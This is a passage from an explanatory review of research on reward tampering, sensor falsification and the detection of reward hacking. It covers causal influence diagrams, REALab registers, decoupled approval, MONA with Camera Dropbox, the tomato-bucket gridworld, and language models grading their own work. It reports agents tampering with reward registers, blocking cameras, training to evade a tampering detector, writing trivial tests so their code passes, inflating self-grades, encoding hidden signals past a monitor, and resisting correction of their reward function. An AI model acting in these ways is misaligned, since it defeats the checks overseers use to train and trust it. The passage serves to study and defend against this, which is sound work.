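Later work hasn't produced a detector that is reliable everywhere. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to notice when a model's internal activity differs from what it was in training. Other researchers had altered the language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appears (*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, 2026). Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach might suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes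 ones.

Other researchers test whether an auditor can extract information that a model has learned to hide. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to hide a secret, and found that several techniques, some of which use the model's internals, made auditors more successful. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to conceal software vulnerabilities from an overseer who doesn't know about them. These models resist elicitation much better than earlier test models.

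The highest recent scores come from *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that compares six language models as detectors of reward hacking. The best three, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast, all had an AUROC of about 0.96. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had 0.817 and raised a false alarm in 35% of innocent cases. The four strongest detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering and did worst on a small group of cases where the model being checked exploited its environment. These results are encouraging for tampering that somebody can recognise, since a benchmark can only score cases with known answers. They don't measure how the detectors would do on the third row of the SmartVault table.

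### When the model has no diamond

So far, the agent's model has contained the diamond somewhere, and the difficulty has been finding it. In the forum post *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that there is a deeper difficulty. What people value depends on variables in their own models of the world, and an agent with a different, perhaps better, model may have no matching variable.

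Suppose the vault's owners care about their diamond because their grandmother wore it. The guard's model records where every carbon atom is now but not where it has been. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy with the same arrangement of atoms, nothing in the model changes. The model is still accurate about what it records, but the owners have lost what they valued. Sometimes the mistake is instead on the human side, when people value something that a correct model would leave out because it doesn't exist.

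Christiano and colleagues reached the same difficulty, which they call ontology mismatch, in one of their exchanges. The builder proposed that people adopt whatever model predicts best and use it to label the hard cases. The breaker replied that the best model might not use the variables "diamond" and "robber", so people would be able to answer questions only about the video. A model might describe people entirely in terms of atoms, or predict social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues hope that people who studied such a model could recognise the right correspondence when they saw it, but couldn't describe how. Friedl and colleagues set the issue aside in their proofs, but they ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the agent's model.

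Some researchers think the mismatch between a learned model's concepts and ours will be small. *Half-baked idea* summarises Wentworth's view from memory: all reasoning systems converge on the same abstractions, and a real diamond is easy to find among them. Its own argument needs only the weaker claim that things people can easily handle have simple descriptions. Christiano and colleagues found the internal workings of large language models partly recognisable and partly not, and thought they might become harder to recognise as the models improved.

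### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have a related puzzle, the distality problem. A frog has cells that fire when a small dark thing moves across its view, and the firing makes it snap its tongue. When a fly passes, it causes an image on the retina, and the image causes the cells to fire. The puzzle is why the firing represents the fly and not the image. Fred Dretske's answer appeals to learning. If an animal can detect the same thing through many different stimuli and can always learn new ones, no single stimulus always accompanies its inner state, and the only constant cause is the thing itself. Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal. Snapping feeds the frog only when there is food in front of it, so the signal represents food. Karen Neander looks at how the detector evolved. Evolution selected it for responding to retinal images as a means of responding to small, dark,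 moving things, and not the other way round, so it represents those things.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, took up this family of theories in a 2023 forum post called *Teleosemantics!* He argued that a map is about a territory when some process has optimised the map to fit the territory. On this view, designers would look to the training process to find out what an agent's concepts refer to. Frogs that snapped at images with no fly behind them went hungry, so real flies influenced which frogs survived. But the vault guard's designers can reward it only for what their cameras and labellers report, so a diamond that the thief has replaced with a perfect fake has no influence on its training.

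## Which training designs remove the gain from tampering?

Designers who can't settle what an agent's concepts refer to can still try to train it so that tampering never increases its reward. Training would then not encourage the vault guard to tape a photograph over the lens, whatever the guard ended up caring about.

Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna analysed designs of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw each design as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. In the vault, one such chain runs from the guard's action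 through the lens to the camera image and on to the reward. If the designers can break every such chain through the lens, the guard has nothing to gain by covering it, however capable it becomes.

A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. The arrows describe how the world really works, so a guard with a false belief about how its percepts relate to the world might plan by different arrows and cover the lens even when the diagram rules out a reason to.

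### Rewriting the reward function

An agent can tamper with its reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a number) or with the information that function receives. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run any code while playing, and an agent could use it to rewrite its score. A self-driving car could instead exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, which would leave the reward function unchanged but give it a false location.

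The four researchers illustrate both kinds of tampering with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. In the version about rewriting the function, the agent earns this reward at each step:

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend D, the reward for a diamond, to be 1 and R, the reward for a rock, to be −1, but the program starts with the values swapped, so it rewards rocks. Two tiles on the grid store D and R, and the agent flips the sign of either number by stepping on its tile. Another tile represents the user, who sets both numbers correctly when the agent visits. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent steps on the D tile, which makes both numbers 1, and then gathers all the rocks and diamonds. A rock and a diamond in the goal area together earn it 2 per step, though the designers would value them at 0.

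While designing his Gödel machine, Schmidhuber proposed that the agent score every future it imagines with its current reward function, so that rewriting the function can't make a plan look better. But the agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees that a new function would change its later choices.

| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | By whatever the reward function will be at each step | Sets both numbers to 1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
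| Foresees the change | By its present function, expecting its later choices to follow any new one | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Ignores the change | By its present function, as if its later choices would follow that one too | Visits the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent that foresees the change to its reward function is the realistic agent from the chess example, which resists correction. The agent that ignores the change resembles the ignorant one, but on the grid this is useful because the user can correct it. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function and one that lets people change it.

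Designers may make this choice without noticing. According to the analysis, some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually does next, may produce agents that foresee the change. Q-learning, which values an action by the best action the agent could take next, may produce agents that ignore it.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if others could read the agent's code, since the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent that foresees the change could also have a reason to interfere if the user's reaction would teach it something about the world. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) develops a practical method of judging by the present objective for agents that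 learn the values of actions, and extends the idea beyond direct tampering with rewards and sensors.

An agent could instead learn its reward function from the user, as long as it can't steer what it learns. In one version, the agent uses the function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a harmless fixed routine. On the grid, the routine is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that this would have led to D = 1 and R = −1, so it gathers diamonds. Stepping on the tiles can't change that prediction. The agent's only reason to influence the user is to get better information. Designers would usually welcome this, but the agent could go as far as interrogating the user by force. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the routine.

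### Fooling the reward function

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help if the agent leaves the function alone and feeds it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the function counts the diamonds and rocks that appear in the goal area in the agent's latest view. Stepping on a special tile adds a picture of a diamond to that view, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. An ordinary agent earns the most reward by collecting four pictures and walking to the goal area. The current function counts those pictures as diamonds, so an agent that judges plans by it would do the same.

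The agent in this example sees the same view that its reward is based on, so the pictures also blind it, which gives it some reason to avoid them. If the vault's owners judged the guard by a separate camera, the guard could cover that camera and still see.

The designers could give the reward function the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. On this grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is the best way to gather the diamond. A function like this exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably does the task, but designers who could write it could simply program those actions. A useful function would have to reward success by any route, and as with Dewey's scored histories, the agent could still gain from any trick that the designers hadn't thought of. This design also doesn't stop an agent from gaining by rewriting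 the reward function, because the original function then no longer runs.

The other remedy follows Hibbard and computes reward from the agent's belief state, the list of numbers its model uses to summarise what it thinks is going on. Suppose the vault guard's model writes 90% confidence in the diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number. After more training, the model might write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the vault had changed. Unless somebody updates the reward function to match, an agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the training, like the guard that would rather not learn to spot glass copies. An agent that plans as if it will keep its present model has no reason to interfere.

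Even then, the reward function has to read the belief state correctly, or the agent may gain from beliefs that the function misreads. The belief state also has to track the diamond. On the grid, tracking the diamond helps a model learn to predict images, because the agent sees the diamond before it puts up any pictures and can clear its view later by adding a fifth. The misled guard's model doesn't track the diamond, so a reward computed from its beliefs would be as high for a photograph as for the diamond itself.

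### A reward the agent can pick up

The diagrams describe what an ideal agent would have reason to do. Testing what trained agents do requires a simulation where tampering is possible, but in most simulations nothing can interfere with the channel that delivers the reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a platform without this protection, a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples and the reward is stored in a register made of two blocks.

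The register's value is the distance between the two blocks along one direction. At each step, the simulator places one block to show the latest reward, measuring from the original position of the other, the reference block. If the reward is 1 and the agent has dragged the reference block 20 units away from the other block, the register reads 21, and every later reading will also be 20 too high. If the agent instead pushes the block the simulator places, the error lasts only one step, because the simulator places that block again at the next step.

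In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples before standing on a sensor that opens the door. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent goes straight to the blocks, carries them off and ignores the apples.

Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a register's reading is from the number written to it, but they have no principled way to tell an agent that sought the false reading from one that caused it by accidentally knocking a block aside. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

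### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a training method on the platform. The agent learns from approval, a score that a supervisor gives to an action after considering its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step. It therefore has no reason to spend several steps walking to a register to tamper with it, but it can still gain by tampering with one within reach.

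If the agent had to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for a score before acting, no action could corrupt its own score, but training would be slow. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, its rule for choosing actions. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

The researchers' smallest example has an honest action with an approval of 1 and a tampering action with an approval of 0. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers with probability q, it can expect these scores:

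- for a question about the honest action, 1 + 10q
- for a question about the tampering action, 0 + 10q

The honest action is always 1 ahead, because the corruption doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about.

This reasoning holds at any one moment, but q changes during training. Suppose the agent tampers, and asks about tampering, 90% of the time in one period and 10% in another of equal length. Most of its questions about tampering fall in the period when it is also corrupting its scores, so the scores for tampering average 8.2, while those for the honest action average 2.8. Uesato and colleagues found that Q-learning went wrong in this way, and corrected it by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. In my example, this brings the averages to 5 for tampering and 6 for honesty. In 98 of 100 runs of the two-action world, the corrected method favoured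 the honest action more than 80% of the time. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling it did so in none.

They then compared several methods on the apple task, counting an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10. The table below includes policy gradients, a method that directly raises the probability of actions that score well.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
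|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards, registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, registers, tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. With policy gradients, decoupled approval matched that rate and scored about 7% lower. Approval alone removed most of the tampering, and decoupling removed most of the rest. In a simpler task where the supervisor disapproved of tampering, approval alone was enough.

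Punishing tampering may not prevent it, because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector was a neural network that lowered the reward when it found signs of tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

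These experiments used an unusually good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and that answered questions throughout roughly 100 million training steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, and couldn't answer nearly as many questions.

The guarantee against tampering also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. An action can break this assumption by raising only its own score. For example, a guard might persuade its owners that persuading owners is an important part of guarding. Later questions about persuasion would then get high scores even with decoupling. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method could still work if such actions are rare enough during training, but they leave this open.

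### Blocking the camera and scoring twice

The approval-trained agents in REALab didn't go out of their way to reach a register because they learned from one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this the centre of their method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with

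reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. Using a causal influence diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no reason to influence later states or rewards. It can still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

Camera Dropbox is a test of sensor tampering on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to deliver one box, but it can push a box in front of the camera, deliver the other unseen, and then deliver the box that was blocking the camera.

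Suppose the honest delivery takes 5 moves, and the trick of blocking the camera to deliver a second box takes 20. The honest delivery earns 0.95 and the trick earns 1.80, so an agent that plans the whole episode blocks the camera. The designers' intended scoring subtracts 1 for the second box, which makes the trick worth −0.20. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for each move to the amount an honest agent could still earn after it under the intended scoring. From the starting position, a move towards the honest delivery leaves 4 moves and gets an approval of 0.96, while a move away from it leaves 6 and gets 0.94. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore moves towards the honest delivery and never starts on the trick.

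As expected, an agent with a one-step horizon delivered one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without blocking. Requiring more boxes to block the camera also made longer horizons safe, but this is of limited use to a designer, who won't know how complicated the easiest way to tamper is.

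In one experiment, MONA training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera. It taught the network to make the delivery without blocking the camera, which took about as many steps as learning this from scratch. MONA therefore changes which behaviour is rewarded most, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

This evidence covers an overseer who already knows how to do the job. The approval in Camera Dropbox comes from a perfect solution to the intended task, and the vault's owners would have less need of a guard if they had such a solution. However, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action reflects how well an expert would do after it, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

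The MONA experiments with language models used much weaker overseers. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same easy test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA training, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests it never saw.

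Training with MONA yields lower reward, which sometimes means lower quality as well. In the second game of its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a mistake until it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved it. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended monitoring instead.

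MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. The model that wrote its own tests could have written code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. If "secure the vault" counted as a single action, a guard could tape up the photograph while doing it. The designers must therefore keep each step small enough to judge. A model may still try a longer trick for reasons it acquired elsewhere, since MONA removes only the encouragement that reinforcement learning would give.

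### Where the approval comes from

The approval must also be independent of what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a task in which a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, so a model that could pass on the nationality would score perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone, by describing English applicants' finances more gloomily, but MONA training did not.

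The researchers then changed the source of the approval. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make a decision, and used the result as the approval. The gloomy summaries came back because they led the frozen copy to the rewarded answer. At the extreme, if an overseer waits to see the final outcome before approving the first step, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

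*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval that a program had to learn. Heath took the results for the original comparison from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. After ordinary training, the neural-network agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes; after MONA training, it blocked the camera in none, with 99.9% honest deliveries. Heath reran only the version that computes its plan exactly, so the neural-network figures are not an independent replication.

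In Heath's own experiments, two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the honest delivery and to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it made the honest delivery only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath notes that the lack of tampering may mean little, since an agent that fails at almost everything has hardly any opportunity to cheat.

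## What have trained agents done when they could tamper?

The REALab agents carried off the blocks that stored their reward, and the Camera Dropbox agents pushed a box in front of the camera. We can't tell from either result what the agents were trying to achieve, just as nobody watching the vault could tell the register-keeper from the misled guard. A trained agent may also be unlike both of them and act from learned habit, repeating actions that training has rewarded without predicting their effects.

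New information can separate these cases, as long as it reaches the agent without further training, which would eventually change a habit too.

| What drives the tampering | Agent learns that tampering no longer raises its reward | Agent learns that the object is gone although the reading is good |
|---|---|---|
| A goal about the signal | Stops | Carries on |
| A false bridge | Carries on | Stops, if it can revise the bridge |
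| A learned habit | Carries on | Carries on |

### The tomatoes and the bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test worlds built at the AI company DeepMind. In one of them, an agent tends a garden of tomato plants, watering each plant by walking onto its tile. A watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so it stays wet for about 33 steps on average. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. One tile holds a bucket, and when the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, whatever its real state. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

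The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each for a million steps, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to use the bucket. They earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score, as one would expect from Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box.

Leike and colleagues accept that the task may seem unfair, because the agent gets no indication that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler. An agent that believed it was a sprinkler would have a false bridge. But these agents were small networks with almost no memory that chose each move from the current picture of the grid, so they couldn't keep track of plants drying out unseen. Largely random moves early in training took them into the bucket, where the reward was as high as it could be, and training strengthened the moves that led back until returning was a habit. We would learn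 little from giving such agents the tests in the table, since they could find out about the bucket only by standing in it.

A language model can learn about a bucket from a sentence. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the same worlds, with up to 50 steps per episode. These are the average tomato scores over 100 episodes:

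| Model | Score for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Best possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

The two GPT models seem to have spent some time in the bucket, but far less than an agent set on the highest score would have. The prompts gave the grid and the available moves but left out the objective, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a well-known test. A model could therefore have stepped into the bucket without knowing it was supposed to water anything. In a boat race world, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the objective raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, out of roughly 45. Running the same comparison for the tomatoes, with another prompt explaining what the bucket does, would help show whether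 the models were confused or pursuing a high score.

Good behaviour can also come from a mistake. In an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the best possible score because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when it was switched off, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

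Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on some of the worlds, though not the tomato world. Before training, these models did badly in the boat race on both the visible and the hidden score. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, because they stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile. They never happened to complete a lap, so training had no better behavior to strengthen. This looks like a habit too, but the boat race has no sensor to tamper with.

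### A satisfaction signal with a reset

Limiting how much reward tampering can earn can make it less attractive. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a limited reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows at every step, and falls when the matching event happens. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and its satisfaction reward at each step is how much the drive fell. The agent can see the numbers, which work like registers meant to record its progress.

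The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent loses reward as its needs grow and regains it as it relieves them. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which is at most 0.75. Finishing the task quickly earns a separate reward of nearly 1.

Metoyer used two tasks from a standard collection of grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In the tampering condition, that action sets all three needs to zero without changing anything in the grid. Metoyer trained the agents for 2 million steps with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

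| Task | Steps for a need to grow from 0 to 1 | Learning signal rescaled in each batch | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In one setting, Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, and they solved it in 11 of 20 runs. In that setting, agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could fill themselves than with no such signal.

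The agents did not behave as if they preferred satisfaction to the task. An agent maximising total reward would have reset its needs once or twice and still reached the goal. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found that this earns at least 1.46 on every one, with later rewards counting slightly less, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. An agent maximising only the satisfaction signal would have pressed the reset at every step, which holds the drive at zero and earns exactly 0.75. The trained DoorKey agents pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, and choosing at random among seven actions would give 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

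A false bridge doesn't explain the result either, because these agents learn which actions to prefer and how much reward to expect, without an explicit model of the grid. They mostly failed to learn the task. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early, but it had partly learned the way there in only 7 of the 77 runs that then failed. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that an agent pressing at random already collects nearly all of the satisfaction signal, and that the frequent small rewards from pressing drown out the rare reward for finishing.

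A large enough penalty for each press of the reset fixed the problem. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that 17 of 20 agents would still press the reset at a penalty of 0.1, but only 7 did. He registered his predictions before each round of training, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. Like Dewey's scored histories, the penalty works only against tricks that the designers know about.

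The study covers one learning algorithm, two small tasks and a reset that was always available. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which might matter a lot because the agents ended up nearly random. A useful next test would be to train agents to solve DoorKey without the reset, then switch it on. An agent that aims for total reward would press the reset once or twice and still reach the goal square. An agent that aims only for satisfaction would stop going there, while one acting from habit would go there as before.

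*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer's follow-up, used a search algorithm to choose the weights and growth rates of the needs, scoring each candidate by how quickly agents learned two tasks with no reset available. The chosen reward also helped agents on a third task not used in the search. Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with that reward. All 20 solved the task when no reset was available, but only 4 of 20 did when one was, so choosing a reward that worked well without tampering had not protected these agents against it.

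### Models that mark their own work

Language models increasingly evaluate their own output during training. In the extreme case, the model's register is a number it writes itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) compared three ways of training a model.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check of the answer |
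| Honest | Yes | An outside check of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method.

When Llama summarised articles and graded itself, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade did not affect reward. So the models were overconfident even without control of the reward, and that control added about 0.37. For film reviews, which have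 a clear right answer, inflation under self-grading was only about 0.20.

Africa and Ting prove that an agent maximising this reward should always tamper. Suppose that honest work earns at most r per step, with r below 1, and that writing the top grade always earns 1. Tampering now instead of later gains the agent at least 1 − r, however much it values future reward, because it can still tamper at the next step. If r is 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 in reward with each honest step.

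But in the Selfgrade condition the grade is the only reward, so a good summary is rewarded no more than a bad one. The training update also covers the answer and the grade together, so it strengthens whatever answer came before a high grade. We would expect low accuracy from a model that was never rewarded for accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model gave up the task in favour of the grade. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, probably because it kept its earlier ability. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but the grade was the only source.

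A habit of writing high numbers would explain these results. Given the overconfidence in the Honest condition, a false belief could also explain them, since a model that thinks its summaries are excellent would grade them highly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show the trained model its own summary next to a better one and ask which is better. If it picks the other summary, it doesn't believe its grades. They could then tell it that an outside judge now sets the reward. A model that was pursuing reward and understood the change should start to write better summaries or grade itself differently, whereas a habit would continue.

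### Does reward become what the agent wants?

The argument that agents will falsify their inputs starts from the premise that an agent values its reward. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), doubts that training by reward usually produces such an agent. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

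In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is recognising rubbish and moving its arm, so training strengthens both computations. If the robot hasn't been thinking about the button, training can't strengthen thoughts about it. Later the robot works out that the button changes it. It foresees that pressing the button would train it to press again and to leave rubbish lying about. Since it wants the rubbish in the bin, it doesn't press. The realistic agent in the chess example leaves its utility function alone for the same reason.

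Turner also answers an argument based on theorems that guarantee certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He compares an agent that leaves some actions untried to a person who never takes a drug and so never learns to want it.

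He makes an exception for an agent that presses the button by accident early in training, because training would then make it press more. He advises keeping the button away until the agent can foresee what pressing does. In the experiments with the bucket, the reset and the self-written grade, the agents could tamper from the first step, so those experiments fall under his exception and don't test his main claim. Metoyer and Africa and Ting did, however, use PPO and REINFORCE, which are among the methods he has in mind.

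Most of the replies under the essay discuss what happens when reward doesn't match the task. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the SmartVault report, thinks that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to beat trying to complete the task, so training should favour it. He accepts that an agent might learn to want the task if reward matched it perfectly in practice, but calls this "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden similarly argues that if human raters are always slightly off, an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. The concept closest to the button had the same advantage when Yudkowsky's watcher mislabelled a scarf as a strawberry.

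Steve Byrnes takes a position in between. He thinks it is hard to predict whether an agent will come to want reward, success at the task, or both, because the two go together in the first examples it meets. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to foresee its own training could also foresee a larger reward, and would pursue it. Turner answers that people noticed that vices lead to more vice, and could avoid them for that reason, long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. The writer gwern makes a broader objection, reported in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a wide range of learning algorithms.

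Suppose a vault guard has trained for years with its register sealed, and then someone gives it the key. Turner's view implies that the guard will leave the register alone, because writing a 1 would train it to stop guarding. Christiano's and Cannell's views imply that a capable guard will write the 1 if it expects this to bring more reward and no punishment, at least if its past rewards sometimes didn't match how well it guarded. On Byrnes's view, the answer depends on what the guard came to want early in training.

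If a guard seized the register, its owners still couldn't tell from that alone whether it cared about the register or the diamond. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. The owners would have to see what the guard did with the register once it had control. A guard that only wanted to protect its values could lock the register and go back to watching the diamond.

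Language models complicate the argument because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He has since said that it makes reward optimisation seem more likely to him than it did then, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. He still predicts that training by reward won't produce a reward optimiser on its own.

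### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that acts to please whatever scores it behaves the same as one that acts on its developers' intentions, as long as the scoring rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. In the vault example, the developers' intentions would correspond to the diamond and the grader's score to the camera image.

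They train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, that present the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers don't just state the preferences in a prompt because models can recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and submitted the code that users would want.

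Early versions of the method had a problem with bridges, where a model follows one source because it takes it as evidence of what another wants. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model could do what the grader rewards because it takes this as evidence of what users want. So the researchers set the grader's rewards against the leadership's wishes. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty, and another copy learns the reverse. A model that follows the grader only as evidence about the leadership should side with the leadership in both cases.

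To check the method, they applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

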